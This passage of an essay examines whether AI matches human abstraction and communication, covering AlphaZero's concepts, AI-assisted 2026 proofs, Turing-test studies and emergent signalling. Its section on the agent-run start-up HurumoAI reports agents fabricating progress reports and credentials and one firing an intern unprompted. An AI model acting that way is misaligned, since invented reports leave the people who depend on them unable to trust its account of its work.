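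Many candidates of this kind are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another player could learn the concept. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions with the same concept. The second tested whether the concept was new. They found the main patterns in the network's numbers for positions from strong human games, and did the same for positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the patterns from human games.

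Each grandmaster first tried to find the best moves in a set of example positions, then saw the moves and continuations AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions with the same concepts. The researchers gave no verbal explanation. All four players did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that goes beyond what humans know but is still within human reach. The experiment supports the first claim fairly well, though it had only four players and no control group, so some of the gain may have come from warming up. The novelty filter would also pass an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use. The claim that the knowledge is within human reach is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers discarded every concept that a weaker network could not learn, and so would probably have thrown out any that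 were truly beyond people.

### What is new in the Riemann proof

Chess is a small closed world. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, is a better test of invention because mathematicians had said in advance what a proof would take. Understanding AI reports that in March, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said he was fairly sure that either "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or someone would have to connect two seemingly unrelated areas. About five weeks before the announcement, he guessed that a proof might come in 2050.

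The hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts 78,628, an error of 130. The proof shows that the error for primes below any number X never grows much faster than the square root of X, which is 1,000 when X is a million.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov found an especially simple proof in the 1960s. To bound the number N of special points on a curve, he built a polynomial that equals zero at each of them *m* times over, as (*x* − 2)³ does three times at *x* = 2. A polynomial of degree *d* that isn't zero everywhere can have at most *d* zeros, counted this way, so

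N × *m* ≤ *d*, and therefore N ≤ *d* / *m*

A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 10 zeros if each zero counts ten times. The method relies on high multiplicity, which can be checked by differentiating the polynomial. Nobody knew how to do the same with whole numbers, which have no derivatives.

In his announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's. He started from a simplified problem that combined two different ideas, one of which was already new, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, an established way to convert one highly symmetrical function into another. They joined the lifts into a chain in which each link imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X links, which means 1,000 conversions in a row for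 the primes below a million.

A later account by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reduces the basic argument to 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and that one of its central ideas is to build objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. Such a conflict can force a number to be 0. For example, 0 is the only non-negative whole number below 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024. Divisibility seems to serve the same purpose here as repeated zeros did for Stepanov.

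By this account, the proof is mainly a new combination of known ideas. Mathematicians have known about theta functions and elliptic curves since the 19th century, and Stepanov's method for more than fifty years. The proof's way of imitating multiplicity may count as a new concept, particularly if it also works elsewhere. The proof would meet the second half of Tao's requirement, a connection between unconnected areas, but not the first, a new type of mathematics.

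Mathematicians were more cautious just after the announcement. James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was deep conceptual work and how much used existing techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. His colleague Jonathan Keating compared the proof with OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. He said the earlier proof combined many things people had already toyed with, whereas the new one seemed to have "completely different ingredients". Both men were judging the proof from 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, without a readable explanation.

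Alpöge, an accomplished number theorist, contributed a good deal by choosing the approach and the simplified problem. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he conceded in a footnote that he was no expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The proof is good evidence that the two together surpassed every mathematician who had tried alone, but weaker evidence about what Claude could have done without him.

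Most of the proof's original length came from detail, not from having more levels of abstraction than a person could handle. Claude's description of it in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. Within five days of the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again with Claude, had cut the code to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* describes how mathematicians in Zagreb used their own AI system to turn the proof into an article. On December 2 Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on its main logic, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Like AlphaZero's concepts, the main idea seems to be one that people can learn once somebody has found it.

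### A proof with less human help

People contributed less to the mathematics of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2008 that quantum computers get no exponential speedup on typical random data, where speed is measured by how many times the computer reads the data. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) explains that they turned the question into one about polynomials. If a low-degree polynomial varies enough from one input to another, at least one bit of the input must have a large influence on it.

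Flipping one of 100 random bits changes their average by only 0.01, but the average also varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It is therefore consistent with the theorem, which rules out any low-degree polynomial that varies a lot while depending only slightly on each bit. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, use its value to work out which bit matters most next, and repeat until, fairly soon, it can estimate what the quantum computer would output.

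The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on November 6, 2026. Its research system, running an Anthropic model that was not yet public, had found the proof on the third day of a run and later improved it twice. According to Root.cz, the key step is a new inequality, which comes from a special way of pairing up strings of bits using determinants. The argument extends earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Again the system assembled a new tool from known parts, but this one is narrower than the device in the Riemann proof and less likely to count as a new concept.

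David Turturean, who works at the company, built the research system, gave it the problem and checked the article. AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft and the Lean code, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Four Stanford researchers had proved a special case in August, so human experts were also making progress on the problem. Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. On this problem, a machine did better than the best experts had, without someone like Alpöge choosing the approach.

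### The invention gap

In both cases, people had posed the question long before a machine answered it. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau told reporters after the Riemann proof that machines are still far better at solving problems than at posing them, and that the questions they come up with are not very important, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*.

A related view is that large language models (LLMs) can combine everything in the literature but cannot go beyond it. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who puts it as "LLMs can't jump". Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto who had been a prominent sceptic about AI in research, takes a middle position. He recently conceded a major bet about what AI could do. He thinks models still can't do certain kinds of high-quality research, but expects that they will before long.

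The invention gap is the difference between finding an existing rule and creating a concept that nobody has supplied. For example, 2 − 3 had no answer until people invented negative numbers, which also let the same arithmetic cover debts, temperatures below zero and steps to the left.

The first three ARC-AGI sets cannot measure this, because a solver can at most recover the rule that a designer put into each puzzle or game. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4, the next in the series, as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test is hard to score, because designers cannot write an answer key for ideas they have not had. Originality alone is a poor measure, since a new idea can be wrong. Johannes Kepler, as Tao recounts in Patel's *Terence Tao*, fitted the five Platonic solids between the spheres of the six known planets and found the result beautiful, but this new model was wrong.

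A better measure would be how much a concept shortens later solutions, compared with the length of its definition. If a definition takes 200 bits to write down and shortens each later solution by 15 bits, it produces a net saving from the fourteenth use, when the total saving reaches 210 bits. A name for a rainy Tuesday in Lisbon would never produce one. This measure still favours concepts that prove useful quickly, in problems the testers have thought to include, so complex numbers would have scored badly for their first century or two.

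### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers and scientists think that machines could never match human abstraction, whatever they achieve on particular problems. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it from 1989. It rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and has four steps:

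1. If a machine could match human mathematicians, some formal system F, a fixed set of axioms and rules, would produce everything they can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that is true but that F cannot prove. In effect, G is "F does not prove this sentence".
3. Human mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. So they can prove something that F cannot, and no machine can match them.

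The first premise assumes that a mathematician never asserts a falsehood. Real mathematicians guess, make mistakes and correct them, and so do language models. If F produced everything they ever assert, it would probably contain contradictions, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems.

The second premise needs the same qualification, that F must be consistent. That requirement is the main problem for the third. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G", but concluding G requires knowing that F is consistent. People have good reasons to believe that simple systems are consistent, but F is supposed to capture all of human mathematical reasoning, and nobody has seen it written down. Confidence in F's consistency is not enough, since Gottlob Frege was confident of his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A machine can also do what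 the human does in step 3, by adopting the consistency of F as a new axiom and moving to a stronger system.

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would be only that, for each machine, people could prove at least one sentence that the machine couldn't. The machine might still prove any number of theorems that people never would.

### The argument from human data

Another objection is that a language model cannot exceed the people whose writing it learned from. Training rewards the model for predicting human text, and a perfect predictor would write exactly what people write, so the best possible model would only match them.

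Text can be harder to predict than to write, which the claim about perfect prediction overlooks. A textbook writer can multiply 89 by 97 and print "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a model that reads "8,633 =" and has to predict the rest must find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. Much of science is like this. Someone can copy out a table of measurements in an afternoon, but predicting its next line may require knowing the law behind it.

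A model can also combine what many people know. If eleven people independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. This works only when their mistakes differ. If everyone has picked up the same misconception, a model that averages their answers will reproduce it.

The claim about training is out of date for leading models. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, and where a program can check the answers, a model can find solutions that no human wrote and learn from them. AlphaZero learned without any human games. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply everywhere, but something like it may remain where answers can't be checked quickly. In his introduction to the interview with Tao, Patel notes that it may take decades to show that a correct theory is right, and that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted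 the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older system. Training that rewarded only accuracy would have favoured Ptolemy's system.

### The argument from the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that people build abstract ideas out of bodily ones. People say that prices "rise" because a pile gets higher as it grows, and they talk about "grasping" an argument as they would a handle. Some critics of AI add that a concept without this bodily basis is empty, and conclude that a machine without a body can manipulate abstract words but has no abstract concepts of its own.

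There is decent evidence that bodily experience shapes how people think, but that doesn't mean every thinker has to start there. People blind from birth learn from how others talk that orange is more like red than like blue. Mathematicians reason about eleven-dimensional spaces, which nobody has physically experienced. Lakoff and Rafael Núñez later argued that mathematics grows out of bodily metaphors. If they are right, models must have acquired enough of that structure from text to prove theorems with it.

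The premise that machines have no bodies is becoming less true, since developers already connect models to cameras and robots. The argument based on it is strongest for skills such as judging whether a wet stone will hold one's weight, where people write down little of what they know, but it is not a good reason to expect a limit in mathematics.

### A model that has read nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a thought experiment to test whether a model can invent. Developers would train the model only on texts written up to 1911, then ask it for general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Those texts already contained most of the theory's parts.

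| Idea | In print by the end of 1911? |
|---|---|
| Space and time form a single four-dimensional whole | Yes (Minkowski, 1908) |
| A person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration | Yes (Einstein, 1907) |
| The mathematics of curved spaces | Yes (Riemann; Ricci and Levi-Civita, 1900) |
| Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts | Yes (Newcomb, 1882) |
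| Gravity is the curvature of space and time | No |
| The equation that relates curvature to matter | No |

The model would have to supply the last two. In modern notation, the equation is

R_μν − ½ R g_μν = (8πG / c⁴) T_μν

where the left side describes curvature and the right side the energy and momentum of matter. One could check a proposed theory without any later data, because Mercury provides a test. General relativity predicts that the orbit turns by an extra 6πGM / (c²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians on each trip round the sun, where G is Newton's constant, M is the sun's mass, c the speed of light, *a* the orbit's average radius and *e* its departure from a circle. That comes to about 0.104 arcseconds per trip. Mercury makes 415 trips in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

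A model might pass this test with a bad theory. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall explained Mercury's orbit by changing the 2 in Newton's inverse-square law to 2.00000016. He chose that number to fit the planet's orbit, while Einstein's theory gives the right answer with no adjustment. Hall's change would also turn the moon's orbit by well over 100 extra arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown showed in 1903 that the moon's motion ruled this out. The texts up to 1911 therefore contain enough evidence to reject Hall's theory, if the model checks it against the moon's motion.

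How the testers word the question matters at least as much. If they ask whether gravity might be a kind of geometry, they have already supplied the concept. They could instead ask for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity and explains Mercury's orbit, but then they have chosen the problem and the evidence, much as Alpöge did for Claude. The hardest test would be to ask only what is wrong with physics. Failure would be hard to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model. Success might be suspect too, since scanned old books often include modern introductions and notes.

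The table also makes the line between new concepts and new combinations look less sharp. Einstein connected a physical idea about falling with an existing branch of geometry, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn in 1912, and he spent part of the next three years on equations that were wrong. General relativity could be called a combination of known ideas, but people call it a new concept because it went on to explain so much, from the expansion of the universe to black holes. The same may be true of the Riemann proof, which is only a few weeks old.

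### Conditions for each sense

| Sense | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples or actions | Beats most first-time players at unfamiliar games | Met, in a harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
| | Does as well in a format that developers had no reason to practise | Untested |
| | Reaches a leading model's level from as few words as a person meets | Untested |
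| More domains | Abstracts in more subjects than any one person | Met |
| | Matches the best expert in every subject | Partly met, most clearly in mathematics |
| More levels at once | Builds correct arguments too large for a person to keep in mind | Met, though much of the size may be detail |
| | Stays accurate at depths where experts fail, with length held constant | Untested |
| Inventing concepts | Finds useful ideas that experts lacked | Partly met, in chess and perhaps in the Riemann proof |
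| | Makes a concept that scientists go on to use for other problems | Untested, because the 2026 proofs are too recent |
| | Produces general relativity from texts up to 1911, without hints | Untested |

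## Communication as a marker of intelligence

People use the word "communication" for at least three abilities: producing fluent language, getting a meaning across to a particular listener, and passing on knowledge so that a group can build on it. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A tourist with a phrasebook and gestures can make himself understood without being fluent. Fluent speakers can fail to convey anything to their listeners, and even two people who understand each other perfectly may leave nothing for others to learn from.

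### The Turing test

The best-known test of machine intelligence relies on conversation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because he thought it absurd to settle the matter by polling people on how they use the word "think". A man and a woman answer an interrogator's written questions from another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

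Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark.

Turing knew that the game favours people. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow, inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's. He replied that this would not matter if a machine did well anyway. A pass would therefore count in a machine's favour, but a failure would not prove that it could not think. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and is wrong by 100.

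Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported in 2025 that a language model had passed the Turing test. Each judge chatted for five minutes on a split screen with a person and a program, then chose which was human. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Judges chose it as the human 73% of the time with this persona and 36% of the time without it. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

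The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, whereas they would have chosen it about half the time if they had been unable to tell it from a person. They had noticed a difference but misread it, since they tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and informality as signs of a person. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

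The effect of the persona is the best evidence of what passing the Turing test shows. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and weights with and without the persona, so whatever doubled its score was not intelligence in the usual sense. Even without the persona, it did well enough to meet Turing's forecast. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He adds that the models seemed to need instructions from people on how to appear human.

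A newer model did not need such detailed help. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and had it write its own instructions. They expected it to fail because they ran the test in Finnish, which has far less text to train on and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on style. One took a missing comma and a Finnish equivalent of "gonna" as signs of a person.

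There were too few judges to rule out that Finns can tell the difference as often as two times in three. Segersven and Henttonen interpret the test as measuring whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world. Passing takes considerable skill, but a highly intelligent foreigner might also fail.

Wellyanto and colleagues made the game harder by having a system imitate a member of the team to his friends and colleagues, using ten years of his messages. These judges chose the system over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real man over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs clearly from chance.

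### The octopus argument

A machine might pass all these tests and still not mean anything by its words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their messages from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them.

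Small talk goes well. When the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear and cannot help. The argument has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers intend by it, and their intentions are about something outside language.
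2. A language model's training data contain only the form of language, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover that relation.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Searle assumes that his Chinese room gives perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predict that a model of this kind would fail a sensitive enough test. Their claim can therefore be partly checked against evidence.

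The first premise is disputed. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mainly from how concepts relate to each other. For example, a country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and people would still recognise them as stamps because of their connection with paying, letters and delivery. A model can learn such connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference to the world as one part of a concept, but one that some concepts lack.

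Bender and Koller answer that a theory of this sort leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intentions. But as *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out, their definition of meaning implies that a translation system with a rich internal model of the world works without meaning if it built that model from language alone. That conclusion reveals little about what the system can do.

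The second premise no longer describes the leading models, which also learn from images and from the results of their own actions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that if the cable also carried pictures, sound and sensor readings, the octopus might have only a practical problem, a shortage of data. Bender and Koller accept that such additions could supply some meaning. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues add that an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". But most of this feedback reaches the model as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training.

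There is also evidence against the third premise. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small world drawn in text. The model could then use direction words that the examples had left out. It still succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and needed the examples only to learn how they were oriented in this world. Other researchers found that text-only models arrange colour words much as people perceive colours.

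*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers similar evidence from words and pictures. A simple mathematical mapping can convert a language model's representation of a word into a vision model's representation of the matching image. Koepke and colleagues compared millions of pictures and captions and found that the agreement may be fairly coarse. It is also unclear whether matching structure is enough to make a representation about a particular thing. A map of one town might happen to fit another town perfectly without being a map of it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines this problem for models trained only on text.

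The third premise is too strong, because form carries a good deal of information about the world. But models can learn this information unevenly. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better, though likely answers still help them.

Bender and Koller are more convincing about listeners, whose skill at finding meaning sometimes leads them to find it where there is none. The castaway accepted "great job" as praise because she assumed that somebody was at the other end, and she supplied the meaning herself. People supply meaning all the time. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person has to work out that this means putting a hand inside their coat.

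### Language and thought in the brain

People readily attribute thought to fluent machines, partly because nearly everyone they meet who speaks well can also think. But the human brain seems to process language and thought largely separately. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than for thought.

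Some evidence that people can think without language comes from brain damage. A large stroke on the left side of the brain can leave a person almost unable to produce or understand sentences. Yet some of these patients can still do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and work out what someone else wrongly believes. If people thought in language, these patients should have lost those abilities too. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities speak fairly well but have trouble reasoning.

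Brain imaging provides similar evidence. Researchers first find a volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read lists of nonsense words. The volunteer then does other tasks in the scanner, such as sums or logic problems. The language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to these tasks, which involve other parts of the brain.

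Fedorenko and her co-authors also argue that languages are well suited to communication. Common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and follow.

The evidence from strokes is limited because most of the patients had used language for decades before they lost it, so they may have acquired some of their concepts through it. A merchant who learns the word "inflation" gains an idea he might never have formed alone, even if he can later use the idea without the word.

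Fluency is poor evidence of reasoning in systems trained on text. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish formal competence, the mastery of a language's patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done. They judge that models are close to human in formal competence but uneven in functional competence.

But a system trained on text may acquire more than language. People write down the results of nonverbal thinking, such as moves in a board game, and a system that has to predict those results may need to model what produced them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello. The researchers could nevertheless read the positions of the pieces on the board from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves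 that were legal in that position.

Language may also matter more to machine thought than to human thought. Reasoning models solve many problems by writing out the steps, and Fedorenko's evidence about brains doesn't show that this is a bad way to think.

### How a signal gets its meaning

Nobody could have settled the meanings of the first words by discussing them. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that shows how meaning can arise without prior agreement. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and chooses one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both win if the act suits the state.

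Suppose a lookout on a hill can see whether a storm or clear weather is coming, and waves a red or a blue flag. A farmer in the valley then covers the hay or leaves it out to dry. The lookout has four strategies, because there are two possible flags for each kind of weather. The farmer also has four, which makes 16 pairs of strategies. If the two kinds of weather are equally likely, the pairs perform as follows.

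| Strategies | Pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A different flag for each kind of weather, and the farmer responds correctly | 2 | 100% |
| A different flag for each kind of weather, and the farmer responds the wrong way round | 2 | 0% |
| The lookout always waves the same flag, or the farmer always does the same thing, or both | 12 | 50% |

In one of the two perfect pairs, red means a storm, and in the other blue does. Nothing about the colours favours either pair, so a flag means "storm" only because of how both people use it.

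The players can find a perfect pair by trial and error, without understanding the game. Suppose the lookout keeps a bag of balls for each kind of weather, and the farmer keeps one for each flag. Each bag starts with one ball for each option. The players draw balls at random to decide what to do, put them back, and add another of the same kind after a success.

If the lookout waves red before a storm and the farmer covers the hay, the chance of red before the next storm rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that the farmer covers the hay on seeing red. Their chance of success in a storm is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%. In clear weather it falls to 42%, because the farmer tends to cover the hay when the flag is red. The average rises only from 50% to a little over 51%, but later successes add to it. Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that, with probability 1,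 players who learn this way end up with one of the two perfect systems.

That result depends on the two states being equally likely. If storms come on nine days in ten, a farmer who always covers the hay succeeds 90% of the time without looking at the flag, so farmer and signaller may never learn to communicate.

### Languages that machines invent

Researchers have had neural networks play larger versions of this game. In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained one network to send a symbol that helped another choose the right picture out of two. The networks learned to do this well without any human words.

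Their success did not show what the symbols meant. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found in 2018 that networks trained in a similar way on photographs could also communicate about patches of random noise. Symbols for "dog" or "boat" would have been useless for that, so the networks were probably signalling low-level features of the images.

The languages that networks invent can also lack the features that make human ones efficient. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks gave the most common items the longest messages, the opposite of what people do. Longer messages were easier to tell apart, and the networks had no incentive to keep them short. When the researchers penalised length, the pattern changed.

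Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017) had agents communicate about 64 objects, each a different combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A language with a word for each property needs only 12 words and can describe a combination nobody has mentioned before. But when the agents had plenty of symbols, they tended to give each object its own code. They described properties separately only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed the memory of the agent that answered questions. Agents can therefore learn to communicate quite easily, but they develop signals for general ideas only under suitable constraints.

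Agents built on language models start with human language, so they have less to invent, but they can still form their own conventions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues paired such agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name. Whole groups settled on one name, though each agent interacted with only one partner at a time.

### Cumulative culture

People can make bicycles, which nobody could invent from scratch, because each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds to it. Researchers call this cumulative culture. Alex Mesoudi and Alex Thornton set out four core conditions for it in 2018: an individual does something new, others learn it, it improves their performance, and the process repeats so that improvements build up.

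Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen demonstrated this on a small scale in 2008. They asked people in small groups to make paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible, and regularly replaced the longest-serving member with a newcomer who had watched the others. Later participants' planes flew further.

A fair test for AI agents is whether successive generations get further than a single agent would with the same total experience. Jonathan Cook and colleagues ran this test in 2024. Their agents learned simple tasks, such as finding goals in the right order, partly by observing agents from the previous generation and partly by exploring alone. The successive generations did better than agents that had the same amount of experience in a single lifetime. This meets the four conditions, though only in small artificial worlds.

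Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) tested groups of language-model agents in a game about giving. An agent could give some of its resources to another, who received double the amount. After each generation, the most successful half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer over the generations, while those running on GPT-4o did not.

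The agents in that experiment built up a habit of cooperation rather than technical knowledge, and the outcome varied considerably between runs. The models are also two years old, so GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence about current agents.

Passing information down a chain can produce cultural change without making the information any better. In 2024 Jérémy Perez and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite or continue each other's texts, as in the game of telephone. Properties such as tone and length drifted towards values typical of the model, especially when the instructions were loose.

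Outside the laboratory, agents can already start sharing what they learn without anyone arranging it, as some did on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. But most of the knowledge that machines add still accumulates through human institutions. For example, after Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, other researchers shortened and explained the proof, often with AI's help.

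### A start-up staffed by agents

A group that stores everything its members tell each other will also accumulate their mistakes. The journalist Evan Ratliff met this problem when he founded HurumoAI, a company staffed almost entirely by AI agents. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes agents who held posts such as co-chief executive and head of marketing and had their own email addresses and phone numbers.

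The agents wrote fluently, but Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what they told him was invented. Ash, the chief technology officer, reported in detail that performance on mobile phones had improved by 40%, when nobody had done any development work. Kyle, the co-chief executive, made up a Stanford degree and an investment of more than a million dollars. Once an agent made something up, its memory stored the invention as a permanent fact, and the agent later recalled it as true.

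A plan that depends on several reports can fail even if only a small share of reports are made up. If each of seven reports has an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

The agents also missed what people meant. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down. Megan, the head of sales and marketing, fired a human intern by voicemail and then wrote to her as if she still worked there.

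Still, when the work was tightly structured, the agents produced a working prototype of an app within three months. Ratliff had to do more work, because he was the only one checking whether the other things the agents reported had really happened. His experience comes from one small company on one commercial platform, and better models may invent less. But any group that relies on shared memory needs a way to trace a claim to its source and withdraw it if it is false. Human organisations use receipts, citations and repeated experiments for this, and they also get it wrong fairly often.

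### New words for machine concepts

People can build on what machines discover only if the machines can communicate it to them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this will require new words, because machines and people have different concepts. Familiar words can mislead. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that responded differently to positive and negative reviews, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment, but the network's concept may only partly overlap with the human one.

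Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to teach a model a new word. They added the word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of better and worse answers. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. They trained a third to stand for the model's own standard for a good answer, so that people could use it in a request and see what the model produced.

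One objection is that new words will be unnecessary because better models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines with superhuman abilities will have more ideas that people lack, so the gap between human and machine concepts should widen. Another objection is that a long description in existing words would do just as well. They answer that a short word lets people combine an idea with others. People could hardly talk about houseboats and courthouses if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one.

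The experiments by Hewitt and colleagues are better evidence that new words can control a model than that such words help people understand it. Length and variety are already human concepts, and naming a machine's concept does not explain it. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and say a useful new word must refer to something just beyond what people already understand. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's ideas from example positions already understood enough to learn them without words.

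Some machine concepts may be too far from human ones to be communicated. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her the network's ten layers of 128 units, its roughly 150,000 connections and every calculation that led to the score. She still can't tell whether the problem was her income, some late payments years ago or her habit of following fans of French film on Twitter.

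Suppose the score is correct, and the network has found a better way to judge credit than any human assessor knows. The bank can still confirm this by waiting to see who repays. But Lucie can't point out a mistake in the reasoning or find out what she should change, and the bank can't easily tell whether the method will still work after a recession or a change in the law. Checking by results is also much harder for decisions whose effects take decades to appear. An economist also can't apply the idea behind the score to some other problem, as people did with inflation. People would benefit from the network's answers, but only machines could develop the idea further.

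## What abstraction and communication leave out

For much of the 20th century, researchers treated chess as a marker of machine intelligence. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it was useless for anything except chess. A good marker should pass three tests:

1. It measures the ability it names, so a system can't get a high score in some other way.
2. It survives being trained for. Developers practise for any test that gets attention, and a high score should still mean the same thing afterwards.
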